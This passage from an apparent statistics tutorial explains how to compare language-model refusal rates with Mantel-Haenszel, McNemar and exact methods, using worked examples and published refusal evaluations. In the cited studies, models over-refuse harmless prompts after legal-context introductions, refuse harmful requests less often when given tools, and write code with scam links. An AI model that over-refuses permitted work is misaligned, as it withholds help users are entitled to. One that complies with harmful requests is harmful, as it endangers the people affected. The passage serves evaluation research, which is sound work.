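The calculation starts from the assumption that the models do not differ within any category. The eight refusals in cybercrime, for example, would then have fallen at random among the 12 answers. Half of those answers are A's, so A would be expected to have four of the refusals. It had five. The variance of A's count in each category is

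(A's prompts × B's prompts × all refusals × all answered prompts) ÷ (n² × (n − 1))

For cybercrime this is (6 × 6 × 8 × 4) ÷ (144 × 11) = 0.73.

| Category | A's refusals | Expected | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Cybercrime | 5 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Fraud | 4 | 3 | 0.82 |
| Harassment | 6 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Misinformation | 3 | 2 | 0.73 |
| **Sum** | **24** | **20** | **2.73** |

A refused four more prompts than expected. The test statistic is the square of this gap divided by the variance, 4² ÷ 2.73 = 5.87. If the models did not differ, the statistic would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 5% of the time. A value of 5.87 gives a p-value of about 0.015.

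Many analysts apply a continuity correction, because refusals come in whole numbers while the chi-squared curve is smooth. They subtract half a refusal from the gap before squaring it, which gives 3.5² ÷ 2.73 = 4.49 and a p-value of about 0.034. Both p-values are below 0.05, but the corrected one is more than twice the uncorrected one, so evaluators should say which one they report.

Cochran's version uses n where Mantel and Haenszel use n − 1, which lowers the variance in the running example to 2.50 and raises the statistic to 6.40. The difference is small with 12 answers in a category and grows as the strata shrink. In a stratum of two answers, Cochran's variance is half the Mantel-Haenszel variance.

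Stratifying helps the test even though both models faced the same mix of prompts. If the evaluator ignored the categories and applied the same test to the totals, A's expected count would still be 20, but the variance would be 3.39, the statistic 4.72 and the p-value 0.030 without a correction. The unstratified test allows the 40 refusals to fall anywhere among the 60 answers. The stratified test fixes the number of refusals in each category, which removes the variation from some categories drawing more refusals than others.

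Silcocks points out that the test, unlike the pooled estimate, does not require a common odds ratio. It can therefore be valid evidence that the models differ even when 5.8 describes some categories poorly. It is less useful when the models differ in opposite directions, because more refusals in one category offset fewer in another.

### Why the totals give a smaller odds ratio

The totals in the running example give an odds ratio of only 3.5, although both models answered the same prompts. Chance explains little of the gap between 3.5 and 5.8. Suppose that B's refusal rates stay as they are and A's odds of refusing are exactly 5.8 times B's in every category:

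| Category | B's rate | A's rate at an odds ratio of 5.8 | A's observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cybercrime | 50% | 85% | 83% |
| Fraud | 33% | 74% | 67% |
| Harassment | 67% | 92% | 100% |
| Misinformation | 17% | 54% | 50% |
| **All prompts** | **53%** | **81%** | **80%** |

Even in this idealised case, overall rates of 81% and 53% give an odds ratio of only about 3.75. (For violence, where B's odds are already infinite, A's rate simply stays at 100%.)

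This happens because multiplying the odds by a fixed number changes a refusal rate a lot when it starts near 50% and very little when it starts near 0% or 100%. Applied to B's overall rate of 53%, an odds ratio of 5.8 would give A a rate of 87%. But the 53% is an average of categories that range from 17% to 100%, and those near 100% have little or no room to rise, so A's average reaches only 81%.

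Statisticians call this mismatch between the totals and balanced strata *non-collapsibility*. The risk difference is collapsible. A's lead is 0 points in violence and 33.3 points in each of the other four categories, for an average of 26.7 points. The gap between the totals is also 26.7 points, because the difference between two averages equals the average of the differences.

The discrepancy is small in the Penn State trial, where adding up the raw counts gives an odds ratio of 1.79, close to the pooled 1.84. Treatment and placebo groups were the same size at each site, so there was no imbalance to correct. The effect was also modest, and placebo success rates ranged only from 10% to 53%. The discrepancy can be larger in refusal data, because a model may refuse nearly everything in one category and very little in another, and two models can differ by a large odds ratio.

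Silcocks gives a more extreme example of seven simulated tables with a true odds ratio of 5. The exposure rate among the controls ranges from 2% to 94%. Adding the tables together gives an odds ratio of about 3.0, and the Mantel-Haenszel formula gives 4.4. Some of that gap may come from imbalance, because the number of controls per case also varies between the tables.

Mantel and Haenszel met the same problem with an adjustment they had published in 1958 with Michael Shimkin. It divided the observed odds ratio of the totals by the odds ratio expected if exposure and disease were unrelated within every stratum. In the running example, if model and refusal were unrelated within every category, each model would be expected to refuse 20 prompts and answer ten. The expected odds ratio would be 1, so the adjustment would leave the observed odds ratio of 3.5 unchanged. A year later, Mantel and Haenszel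 criticised their earlier index as biased towards 1. Keiding and Clayton observe that this criticism makes sense only if the aim is to estimate the odds ratio within the strata.

The odds ratio of 3.5 is also correct, but it is a marginal odds ratio, which compares the odds of refusal for a prompt drawn at random from the whole set of 30. The 5.8 is a conditional odds ratio, which compares them for a prompt from a given category. If one evaluator reported 3.5 and another 5.8, a reader might conclude that they had found gaps of different sizes, although both figures come from the same 60 answers.

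The choice of prompts also affects the two measures differently. Suppose the evaluator adds a sixth category of six prompts, all of which both models refuse. The pooled odds ratio remains 5.8, while the odds ratio from the totals falls from 3.5 to 3.2 and the risk difference falls from 26.7 points to 22.2. The pooled odds ratio is more stable, but it does not show how often the models behave alike. An evaluator who reports it should name the strata and include both models' refusal rates.

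*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) shows why an analysis should name its strata. Each model received 1,600 prompts in a balanced design that varied the relationship in the scenario and three other features, with 320 prompts for each type of relationship. The paper defines its odds ratio from two overall non-refusal rates. Because the design is balanced, an uneven mix of the other features cannot distort the comparison. But the odds ratio is marginal, averaged over 64 kinds of scenario, so it will tend to be closer to 1 than one that compares relationships within each kind.

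### Published refusal studies

Searches up to December 2026 found no published refusal evaluation that pools its harm categories with the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio. They may have missed one where the method appears only in an appendix or in analysis code. Several recent studies of refusals use Mantel-Haenszel methods for other purposes.

The most detailed is *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), an audit of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Its approach comes from studies of exam fairness, which group test-takers with similar overall scores into strata and check whether one group of people still finds a particular item harder. Here the test-takers are language models and the items are prompts. For each of 398 prompts, Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated tendency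 to refuse, made a two-by-two table of passes and failures for each band, and pooled the three tables with the formula above.

With 32 models spread over three tables, large odds ratios can easily arise by chance, and testing 398 prompts makes this more likely. The researchers therefore simulated 5,000 sets of responses in which the developers did not differ and recorded the most extreme odds ratio in each. They flagged the 13 prompts whose odds ratios were more extreme than 95% of those maxima. A separate cut-off for each prompt, which does not account for the number of prompts tested, would have flagged 94.

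In the audit, when the researchers matched models on their tendency to refuse within one of HarmBench's seven harm domains, instead of across the whole benchmark, only two prompts remained flagged, both about cybercrime. Two models with the same overall score can refuse at different rates within a domain, so some of the original flags may have come from matching on the overall score. Stewart and colleagues caution that the narrower matching may also have hidden real differences between developers, because it uses the same prompts to match the models and to compare them.

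Their comparison of closed and open-weight models shows what conditioning can remove. Closed models passed 77.6% of the prompts on average and open-weight models 50.7%, yet no prompt was flagged after matching. The audit set aside overall differences in refusal to look for unusual prompts. Someone who wants to know which group refuses more needs the original rates, because an odds ratio conditional on the tendency to refuse would hide the answer.

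Two studies of the software that runs language models use the method as one check among several. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests a technique in which a small draft model proposes text and a larger target model verifies it. The study treats each pair of draft and target models as a stratum and pools the odds ratios across pairs. In one phase, the safety label changed in only ten of 2,859 comparisons, which leaves little for any pooled odds ratio to detect.

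In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026), Kadadekar examined whether a model's refusals depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. The Mantel-Haenszel analysis and two other tests found no overall effect, but the study could reliably detect only changes of at least 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 answers that switched between safe and unsafe, 28 became unsafe. The overall null result therefore does not rule out a small effect in one direction.

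Other evaluators report differences in refusal rates instead. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) sent models the same 100 prompts in English and Somali and reported the gap in percentage points, with a confidence interval and a test that both use the pairing of prompts. It treats its per-category results as exploratory. Pooling those categories with the Mantel-Haenszel formula would adjust for harm category, but models can still refuse two prompts in the same category at very different rates. Since every prompt appears in both languages, each prompt can be its own stratum.

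## Using the pairing of prompts

To use the 30 matched pairs in the running example, the evaluator needs a record for every prompt. Suppose that record shows 12 discordant pairs and 18 *concordant* ones, in which both models refused or both answered:

| Category | Both refused | Only A refused | Only B refused | Both answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cybercrime | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
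| Fraud | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Harassment | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Misinformation | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **All prompts** | **14** | **10** | **2** | **4** |

The refusal counts are the same as before. A and B refused the same 14 prompts, and A refused ten more that B did not, for a total of 24. B refused two that A did not, for a total of 16.

### What the category tables leave out

As the fraud prompts showed earlier, the same category tables are compatible with different amounts of overlap between the models' refusals. The overlap affects the p-value:

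| Overlap between the models' refusals | Only A refused | Only B refused | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| As in the running example | 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
| As small as possible | 12 | 4 | 0.077 |

A refuses eight more prompts than B in every row, but a split of 8 to 0 is much stronger evidence than a split of 12 to 4. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test on the category tables gives a p-value of 0.034 (with the continuity correction) in all three cases, because it treats the two models' answers as independent within a category. The test therefore understates the evidence when the models' refusals overlap heavily and overstates it when they barely overlap. Heavy overlap is more common, since most models tend to refuse blatant requests.

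### A stratum for every prompt

The Mantel-Haenszel formula works with strata of any size, so the evaluator can make each prompt its own stratum, with one answer from A and one from B. Each table then holds only two answers (n = 2), and there are four possible tables:

| Outcome | Pairs | ad/n for each pair | bc/n for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refused | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A refused | 10 | 1/2 | 0 |
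| Only B refused | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both answered | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The top sum is 10 × 1/2 = 5 and the bottom sum is 2 × 1/2 = 1, so the odds ratio is 5. The halves always cancel, so the odds ratio is always the ratio of the two discordant counts, here 10 ÷ 2. The 18 concordant pairs drop out of the calculation, as the violence category did earlier.

The variance formula simplifies too. P is 1 and Q is 0 for a prompt that only A refused, and P is 0 and Q is 1 for a prompt that only B refused, so the middle term is zero. The outer terms are 5 ÷ (2 × 5²) = 1/10 and 1 ÷ (2 × 1²) = 1/2. Silcocks derives the general result that the variance of the logarithm is the sum of the reciprocals of the two discordant counts. Here the variance is 0.6, the standard error is 0.77 and the approximate 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 23. The two prompts that only B refused account for five-sixths of the variance.

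The test changes in the same way. Each discordant pair contains one refusal, which would be equally likely to come from A or B if the models did not differ. A's expected count per pair is therefore 1/2, with a variance of 1/4. Over 12 discordant pairs, A's expected count is six, with a variance of 3, but A had ten refusals. The statistic is 4² ÷ 3 = 5.33, which gives a p-value of 0.021.

This is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Its usual form is (10 − 2)² ÷ (10 + 2), which also equals 5.33. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, note that the two statistics are algebraically the same. Cochran's variance would double the statistic to 10.67, so it is unsuitable for single pairs.

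The ratio of discordant counts estimates an odds ratio even though prompts differ in how often they draw a refusal. Suppose B refuses a certain prompt half the time and A's odds are five times as high, so that A refuses it 83% of the time. If the two answers are independent draws, only A refuses in 42% of attempts (0.83 × 0.5) and only B in 8% (0.17 × 0.5), a ratio of 5. If B refused a more blatant prompt 90% of the time, A would refuse it 98% of the time. The two figures would be 9.8% and 2.0%, again a ratio of 5. The blatant prompt produces fewer disagreements, but they split in the same proportion. (Ordinary logistic regression with a separate intercept for each prompt would badly overstate the ratio.)

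### Exact and mid-p values

With only 12 discordant pairs, the evaluator can calculate the p-value exactly instead of using the chi-squared curve. If the models did not differ, each discordant pair would be like a fair coin toss. Twelve tosses have 4,096 possible sequences, of which 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 contain two heads or fewer. Another 79 contain two tails or fewer, so the exact p-value is 158 ÷ 4,096 = 0.039.

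*Classical Methods of Analysis of Matched Data*, a textbook chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, recommends this calculation when either discordant count is below about ten. Fagerland and colleagues advise against it in all cases because it is too cautious. They prefer the *mid-p* value, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. In the running example, the probability of exactly two heads is 66 ÷ 4,096 = 0.016. Subtracting half of this from each tail lowers the p-value from 0.039 to 0.022 (calculated from unrounded values).

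Their advice rests on a calculation of how often each test raises a false alarm. They covered 9,595 scenarios with ten to 100 pairs and no true difference, using a significance threshold of 5%. The results for ten to 30 pairs are the most relevant to small evaluations:

| Test | Average false-alarm rate | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Mid-p | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| McNemar, uncorrected | 3.5% | 5.3% |

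The exact test is conservative, which makes real differences harder to detect. For a 25-point difference, Fagerland and colleagues found that the exact test needed 49 pairs on average to reach an 80% chance of a significant result, while the mid-p test needed 43. Of the two, only the exact test guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5% when its assumptions hold, but the mid-p test's rate stayed below 5% in every scenario they examined.

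The choice between the exact and mid-p versions of the test can decide whether a small result counts as significant. In one of their examples, doctors checked 21 children for over-reactive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children had the condition only afterwards and one had it only before. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039, so only the mid-p value is below the usual 0.05 threshold. An evaluator should therefore choose the version before seeing the counts. Mid-p is a reasonable default for a few dozen prompts.

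The exact method also gives a confidence interval. A alone refused in ten of the 12 discordant pairs (83%), and the exact 95% interval for that share runs from 51.6% to 97.9%. Converting each limit to odds gives an interval for the odds ratio from about 1.07 to 47. The upper limit is twice that of the approximate interval because B alone refused in only two pairs, too few to estimate precisely how rarely that happens.

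Larger studies have the same difficulty if one kind of disagreement is rare. IARC gives the example of a study of 63 women with endometrial cancer, each matched with a woman without it. In 29 pairs only the woman with cancer had taken oestrogen, and in three only the other woman had. The ratio of these two counts is 9.7, with an exact interval from 3.0 to 49.6.

### Adding pairs across categories

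Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, so they share its category, wording and severity. Differences between fraud prompts and violence prompts therefore cannot distort a comparison made within each prompt, and the evaluator can add the discordant pairs across categories without adjusting for category again. The categories couldn't support conclusions on their own, since none has more than four discordant pairs. The exact p-value is 0.63 for the three-to-one split in cybercrime and 0.50 for the two-to-zero split in harassment.

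Pairing controls only for what the two answers have in common. If model A ran with a cautious system prompt and model B ran without one, the discordant pairs would reflect the system prompt as well as any difference between the models.

Using the sum to test whether the models differ at all assumes that the pairs are independent and that, if there is no difference, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Instability Floors* that the second assumption holds even if a model's answers vary at random, provided that there is one answer per case under each condition. (Several answers per prompt need other methods.) They studied language models that make clinical decisions and found that repeating an identical case changed the model's action in 8.7% of comparisons.

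Some of the 12 disagreements between A and B could likewise be random variation, since A's own responses might change on a second run. The evidence of a difference between the models is therefore the ten-to-two split, not the number of disagreements. Bellibatlu and colleagues also warn that opposite effects can cancel, as in the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test.

The estimate of 5 also assumes that the odds ratio is the same for every pair, because each pair is its own stratum, according to lecture notes from Rutgers University. If the odds ratios differ, the estimate is still an average, but categories with more discordant pairs count more. A was the one that refused in 75% of the discordant pairs in both cybercrime and fraud, and in 100% of those in both harassment and misinformation. The overall 83% weights these shares by the number of discordant pairs, which was four each for cybercrime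 and fraud and two each for harassment and misinformation.

### Three odds ratios from the same answers

The odds ratios calculated so far for the running example are 3.5, 5.8 and 5.0. Each uses a different rule for which of A's answers to compare with which of B's.

Suppose each of A's 30 responses were matched at random with one of B's, regardless of prompt. A refused 24 prompts and B answered 14, so an average of 24 × 14 ÷ 30 = 11.2 pairs would have a refusal from A alone. An average of 6 × 16 ÷ 30 = 3.2 pairs would have a refusal from B alone. The ratio of these two averages is 3.5, the same as the ratio from the totals. Random matching within each category gives the pooled ratio of 5.8, and matching by prompt gives 5.0.

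| Odds ratio | Answers compared | Only A refused | Only B refused | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Any two | 11.2 | 3.2 | How do the overall odds of refusal compare on this mix of prompts? |
| 5.8 | Two from the same category | 9.67 | 1.67 | How do the odds compare within a category? |
| 5.0 | Two to the same prompt | 10 | 2 | How do the odds compare on the same prompt? |

The difference between 5.8 and 5.0 comes from a third of a pair in each column, so it isn't meaningful. In larger evaluations, the same-prompt ratio is often further from 1 than the category ratio because prompts within a category also differ in how readily models refuse them. Here, the models shared slightly fewer refusals than random matching within categories would produce, which moved the same-prompt ratio closer to 1.

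For models that answered the same prompts, the odds ratio of 5.0 and its interval use the most information. But the odds of refusing a given prompt have a clear meaning only if a model's answers vary from run to run. If an evaluator removes that randomness and a model always gives the same answer, its refusal rate on each prompt is either 0% or 100%. The 5.0 then means that there are five prompts that only model A refuses for every one that only model B refuses.

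The risk difference avoids this complication. It is (10 − 2) ÷ 30, or 27 percentage points, with or without pairing, and pairing changes only its interval. By the simplest normal approximation, the 95% interval is 4 to 50 points if the evaluator treats the answers as independent and 6 to 47 points if the evaluator accounts for the pairing.

### Harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts

The same steps apply when one model answers a harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart. In the earlier example, a model refused nine of ten harmful prompts and two of their ten counterparts, which gave an unpaired odds ratio of 36. At least two different records fit those figures:

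| Both refused | Only harmful refused | Only harmless refused | Both answered | Paired odds ratio | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 1 | infinite | 0.016 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0.039 |

In almost all the discordant pairs, the model refuses only the harmful request, as it should if it can recognise harm. This makes the paired odds ratio very unstable, since a single reversed pair, in which the model refuses only the harmless request, lowers it from infinity to 8. Larger sets have the same problem. On the 100 plain-text pairs that Zhang and colleagues took from JailbreakBench, Qwen refused 92% of the harmful requests and 11% of the harmless ones. The unpaired odds ratio is 93, but the paired odds ratio could be anywhere from 11 to infinity, because those two rates allow between zero and eight reversed pairs.

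McNemar's test is also less useful here, because few people doubt that a model refuses more harmful prompts than harmless ones. The test ignores the concordant pairs, which are more interesting. A model that refuses both prompts has over-refused, and one that answers both has complied with a harmful request. All four counts are therefore worth publishing.

Paired methods, unlike the ratio of odds ratios, also suit a comparison of two models on the same prompts. For each model, the evaluator can mark a harmful-harmless pair as a pass if the model refused only the harmful prompt and as a fail otherwise. McNemar's test then compares the number of pairs that only the first model passed with the number that only the second passed. Pairs that share an unsafe prompt are not independent, so XSTest needs extra care.

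### Refusals with and without tools

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) used McNemar's test to compare two conditions instead of two models. The researchers sent harmful requests with images to 11 models, once without tools and once with tools for zooming, tagging images, reading text and running code. The requests came from HoliSafe (4,016 requests), VLSBench (2,241) and MM-SafetyBench (1,680). A judge model labeled whether each response was a failure to refuse, and its labels matched human labels on 97 of 100 sampled responses.

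The table gives results for three of the models. The first number in each cell counts requests that the model refused only without tools, and the second counts those it refused only with tools. The ratio of the two is in brackets.

| Model | HoliSafe | MM-SafetyBench | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 and 96 (2.4) | 146 and 58 (2.5) | 171 and 60 (2.9) |
| GPT-5.4 | 194 and 115 (1.7) | 113 and 71 (1.6) | 201 and 141 (1.4) |
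| Kimi-K2.5 | 297 and 214 (1.4) | 192 and 126 (1.5) | 236 and 192 (1.2) |

The first count was larger in all 33 combinations of model and benchmark, and every p-value was below 0.05. The weakest result, for Kimi-K2.5 on VLSBench, had a p-value of 0.038 and would not be significant after a strict correction for 33 tests. The consistent direction is more persuasive than any single borderline result, although the 33 tests reuse the same requests.

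Takehi and colleagues tested each benchmark separately, but one could also add up the discordant pairs across benchmarks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the totals are 545 in one direction and 214 in the other, a ratio of 2.5. This pooled ratio describes the model fairly well because its ratios on the three benchmarks are close.

Claude's VLSBench results also show how much pairing can help. Claude failed to refuse 8.7% of requests without tools and 13.7% with them. Using different requests in the two conditions would have almost doubled the variance of the difference, so an unpaired study would have needed about twice as many requests for the same precision.

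Readers can check a paired analysis by dividing the difference between the discordant counts by the number of pairs, which should give the change in the refusal rate. For Claude on VLSBench, (171 − 60) ÷ 2,241 is 5.0 percentage points, which matches the published rates. For Qwen3-VL on the same benchmark, the discordant counts of 324 and 224 imply a change of 4.5 points, but the published failure rates differ by 16 points, so the counts and rates cannot describe the same full set of answers. Both indicate more failures with tools, but the size of the increase for Qwen3-VL is uncertain.

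### Five topics in one test

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) pooled pairs across categories as described above. The study used 200 harmless prompts from each of five OR-Bench topics: violence, sexual content, harmful behaviour, unethical behaviour and illegal activity. Four small open models received each prompt on its own and again after an introduction, such as a claim to be legal counsel at a national supreme court. For each combination of model, language and introduction, one exact McNemar test covered all five topics.

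With the supreme-court introduction in English, over-refusal rose from 7.3% to 13.2% for Llama 3.1, from 10.7% to 21.8% for Gemma 4 and from 5.6% to 12.2% for Apertus. All three increases remained significant after a correction for 20 tests. Qwen 3's rate barely changed, from 2.2% to 2.6%. The paper reports only refusal rates and p-values, so readers need its released data to get the discordant counts and calculate the paired odds ratios.

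The combined test can hide differences between topics, as the results for Apertus show:

| Topic | French: no introduction | French: supreme court | German: no introduction | German: supreme court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 2% | 32% | 1% | 2% |
| Sexual content | 1% | 27% | 0% | 4% |
| Harmful | 0% | 15% | 1% | 3% |
| Unethical | 1% | 19% | 4% | 6% |
| Illegal | 4% | 32% | 4% | 4% |

The combined increase is significant in both languages. In French the rate rose in every topic, but in German it did not change for illegal activity and rose most for sexual content. The German p-value of 0.011 is evidence of an increase in at least one of the five topics, not in each of them.

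The tests were also one-sided, so they could detect only an increase in refusals. That is reasonable if the researchers chose the direction in advance, but Kucherenko and colleagues describe the increase as surprising. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values. The large effects would remain significant, but Qwen's result for an introduction claiming to be a defence lawyer, which has a corrected p-value of 0.045, would not. The paper's results table marks this result as significant, although the main text treats Qwen's changes as not significant.

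### Missing answers remove whole pairs

If one model's answer to a prompt is missing, the other model's answer to that prompt cannot be used in a paired analysis either. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It tested whether seven models would write code containing links to scam sites in response to 1,377 ordinary programming requests. It measured malicious code rather than refusal, but the analysis has the same form. GPT-5 produced malicious code on 216 prompts where Gemini 2.5 Pro did not, and the reverse happened on 91. McNemar's statistic is 50.9, which is very strong evidence of a difference.

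Gemini's content filter blocked 553 of the requests, and the researchers counted these as safe outcomes. When they kept only the 637 prompts for which all seven models produced code, the difference between Gemini and GPT-5 was no longer significant. The full analysis compares the models as a user would experience them, including their filters, while the restricted one covers only the code they produce when no request is blocked. Evaluators studying refusals usually want the full analysis, because dropping blocked prompts would discard the outcome they are measuring.

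## What goes wrong when categories hold only a few prompts

Suppose a model refuses all five fraud prompts in an evaluation. The most common formula for a 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed refusal rate and n is the number of prompts. Here p = 1, so the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if five refusals were enough to prove that the model never complies with a fraud request.

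A model that refuses only 70% of fraud prompts still has a 17% chance of refusing five in a row. The lower limit of an exact 95% interval is the refusal rate r at which five refusals out of five would happen 2.5% of the time, so r⁵ = 0.025 and r is about 48%. Five refusals out of five are therefore compatible with a compliance rate as high as 52%.

### Intervals for one category

The first formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. Five observations are not many. Three other intervals suit small categories better:

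- The Wilson interval also uses the bell curve, but for each candidate rate it calculates the standard error from that rate instead of from the observed one. Its limits are (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.
- The Clopper-Pearson interval is the exact one above. It leaves out a rate only if a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5%.
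- The Beta interval starts from the assumption that every refusal rate between 0% and 100% is equally plausible. After the results are in, the plausible rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + refusals and 1 + answers, and the interval is the middle 95% of it.

| Method | 5 of 5 refused | 4 of 5 refused | Chance of containing a true rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% | 45% to 115% | 40% |
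| Wilson | 57% to 100% | 38% to 96% | 92% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 48% to 100% | 28% to 99% | 99% |
| Beta | 54% to 99.6% | 36% to 96% | 92% |

The last column assumes five prompts and a model with a true refusal rate of 90%. That model refuses all five prompts 59% of the time, and the normal approximation then gives a zero-width interval at 100%, which excludes the true rate.

The *coverage* of an interval method is the share of its intervals that contain the true value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0% and 100%, and for each rate they generated 200 data sets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for five questions, averaged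 over true rates in the same way, gives a coverage of 64%.

The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to their target coverage at every sample size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The bootstrap, which builds an interval by repeatedly resampling the observed data, did about as badly as the normal approximation. If all five observed responses are refusals, every resample also consists of five refusals, so the interval has zero width.

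The simulation favours the Beta interval because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes, which guarantees 95% coverage on average. When they drew the rates from narrower ranges, the Beta intervals were too wide in small samples, which is safer than being too narrow. The Wilson interval needs no prior assumption about the rate, so it is a reasonable default for a single harm category.

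Bowyer and colleagues also warn that a benchmark's total size doesn't justify the normal approximation when the benchmark consists of distinct sub-tasks. For example, a suite of 500 prompts split evenly into 50 categories has only ten prompts per category.

The odds ratio for one category is even less stable than the refusal rate. In the same study, exact intervals for the odds ratio between two models had no finite upper limit in 43.5% of simulations with three questions per model and 17% with ten. This happens whenever the first model succeeds on every question or the second fails on every one. The probability of this is 31% with five questions per model. It is much higher for two models that usually refuse, because if the first model's true refusal rate is 95%, it refuses all five prompts in 77% of categories.

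### Few large categories or many small ones

Pooling the categories helps, but the guarantees behind the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio apply only in the limit. An estimator *converges* if it gets ever closer to the true value as the data grow. Liu and Agresti (1996), in *Mantel-Haenszel-Type Inference for Cumulative Odds Ratios with a Stratified Ordinal Response*, distinguish two ways for data divided into strata (here, harm categories) to grow. In the large-strata case, the number of strata stays fixed and each one receives more observations. In the sparse-strata case, the strata stay small and their number increases.

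The Mantel-Haenszel estimator converges to the true odds ratio with either a few large strata or many sparse ones, provided that the odds ratio is the same in every stratum. Breslow (1981), in *Odds Ratio Estimators When the Data Are Sparse*, studied four common estimators in the sparse-strata case and found that only two approach the true odds ratio: the Mantel-Haenszel estimator and a form of maximum likelihood that conditions on the totals in each table.

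An evaluation with ten categories of five prompts has too few prompts per category for the large-strata case and too few categories for the sparse-strata case. The matched-pairs analysis treats each prompt as a stratum, so it clearly belongs to the sparse-strata case, but the running example has only 12 discordant pairs. The Mantel-Haenszel estimator converges in both cases, and although this doesn't establish how large the error is with 50 prompts, it is still a reason to prefer the estimator, since the evaluator doesn't have to decide which limit is more relevant.

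### How logistic regression can square the odds ratio

Many analysts would instead use logistic regression and give each stratum its own intercept, which sets how readily the models refuse in that stratum. The log odds of refusal equal the intercept for model B, and the intercept plus the logarithm of the common odds ratio for model A. Ordinary maximum likelihood estimates the intercepts and the odds ratio together, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable.

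With a stratum for every prompt, this method goes badly wrong. The fitted values have to satisfy two conditions. In each stratum, the fitted refusal probabilities of the two models must add up to the number of refusals observed there. Across all strata, A's fitted probabilities must add up to A's total number of refusals. For the running example, with its ten prompts that only A refused and two that only B refused, the calculation goes as follows:

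1. If both models refused a prompt, the fitted probabilities must add up to 2, so both are 1. If both answered, both are 0. These 18 pairs fit perfectly whatever the odds ratio is, and they drop out.
2. In a discordant pair the probabilities must add up to 1. If A's is p, B's is 1 − p. Since the odds ratio is common to all pairs, p is the same in each of the 12.
3. A refused ten of these 12 prompts, so 12p = 10 and p = 5/6.
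4. A's odds of refusal are therefore 5/6 ÷ 1/6 = 5, and B's are 1/6 ÷ 5/6 = 1/5.
5. The odds ratio is 5 ÷ 1/5 = 25.

Suppose two models answer the same prompts and disagree on 12 of them, with only A refusing ten and only B refusing two. The correct paired estimate of the odds ratio is 10/2, or 5, but a logistic regression with a separate intercept for each prompt gives 25. The regression fits refusal rates of 10/12 for A and 2/12 for B on these prompts, then divides A's odds of 5 by B's odds of 1/5, which counts the same split twice. Breslow and Day derive the general result in a textbook from the International Agency for Research on Cancer. More prompts wouldn't help, because each one adds an intercept that the regression has to estimate from two answers.

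The exaggeration shrinks quickly as strata grow. For odds ratios near 1, the logarithm of the estimate is too large by a factor of about n/(n − 1), where n is the number of answers in a stratum. This factor is 2 for pairs, which squares the odds ratio, but only 1.11 for five prompts answered by two models (10 answers). With harm categories as strata, logistic regression gives an odds ratio of about 5.7 in the running example, almost the same as the Mantel-Haenszel value of 5.8. The exaggeration is a serious problem when every prompt has its own intercept, which an analyst might add to account for the pairing.

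Liu and Agresti compared the two approaches in simulations with ten strata, as many as the evaluation has categories. Their outcomes had three ordered levels, like compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, so they used an extended version of the Mantel-Haenszel formula. The table shows their results for a true odds ratio of 2, with 10,000 simulated data sets per row. Each estimate is the average log odds ratio, converted back to an odds ratio. The false-alarm rates come from separate simulations with no true difference and a 5% significance threshold.

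| Answers per stratum, by group | Regression: estimate | Mantel-Haenszel: estimate | Regression: false alarms | Mantel-Haenszel: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 2.04 | 2.01 | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| 2 and 3 | 2.38 | 2.10 | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| 1 and 1 | 3.46 | 1.95 | 14.2% | 1.7% |

Ten categories with five answers from each model fall between the first two rows, where the Mantel-Haenszel estimate is close to the true value. However, Liu and Agresti made all three outcomes equally likely in one of the groups. Outcomes in safety evaluations of harmful prompts are usually far more lopsided, which changes how accurate the estimate is.

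### A worked case with high refusal rates

Suppose that in every category, model A refuses 95% of harmful prompts and model B refuses 85%. The true odds ratio is (95 ÷ 5) ÷ (85 ÷ 15) = 3.35. An evaluator sends each model five prompts in each of ten categories and gets 100 independent answers in total.

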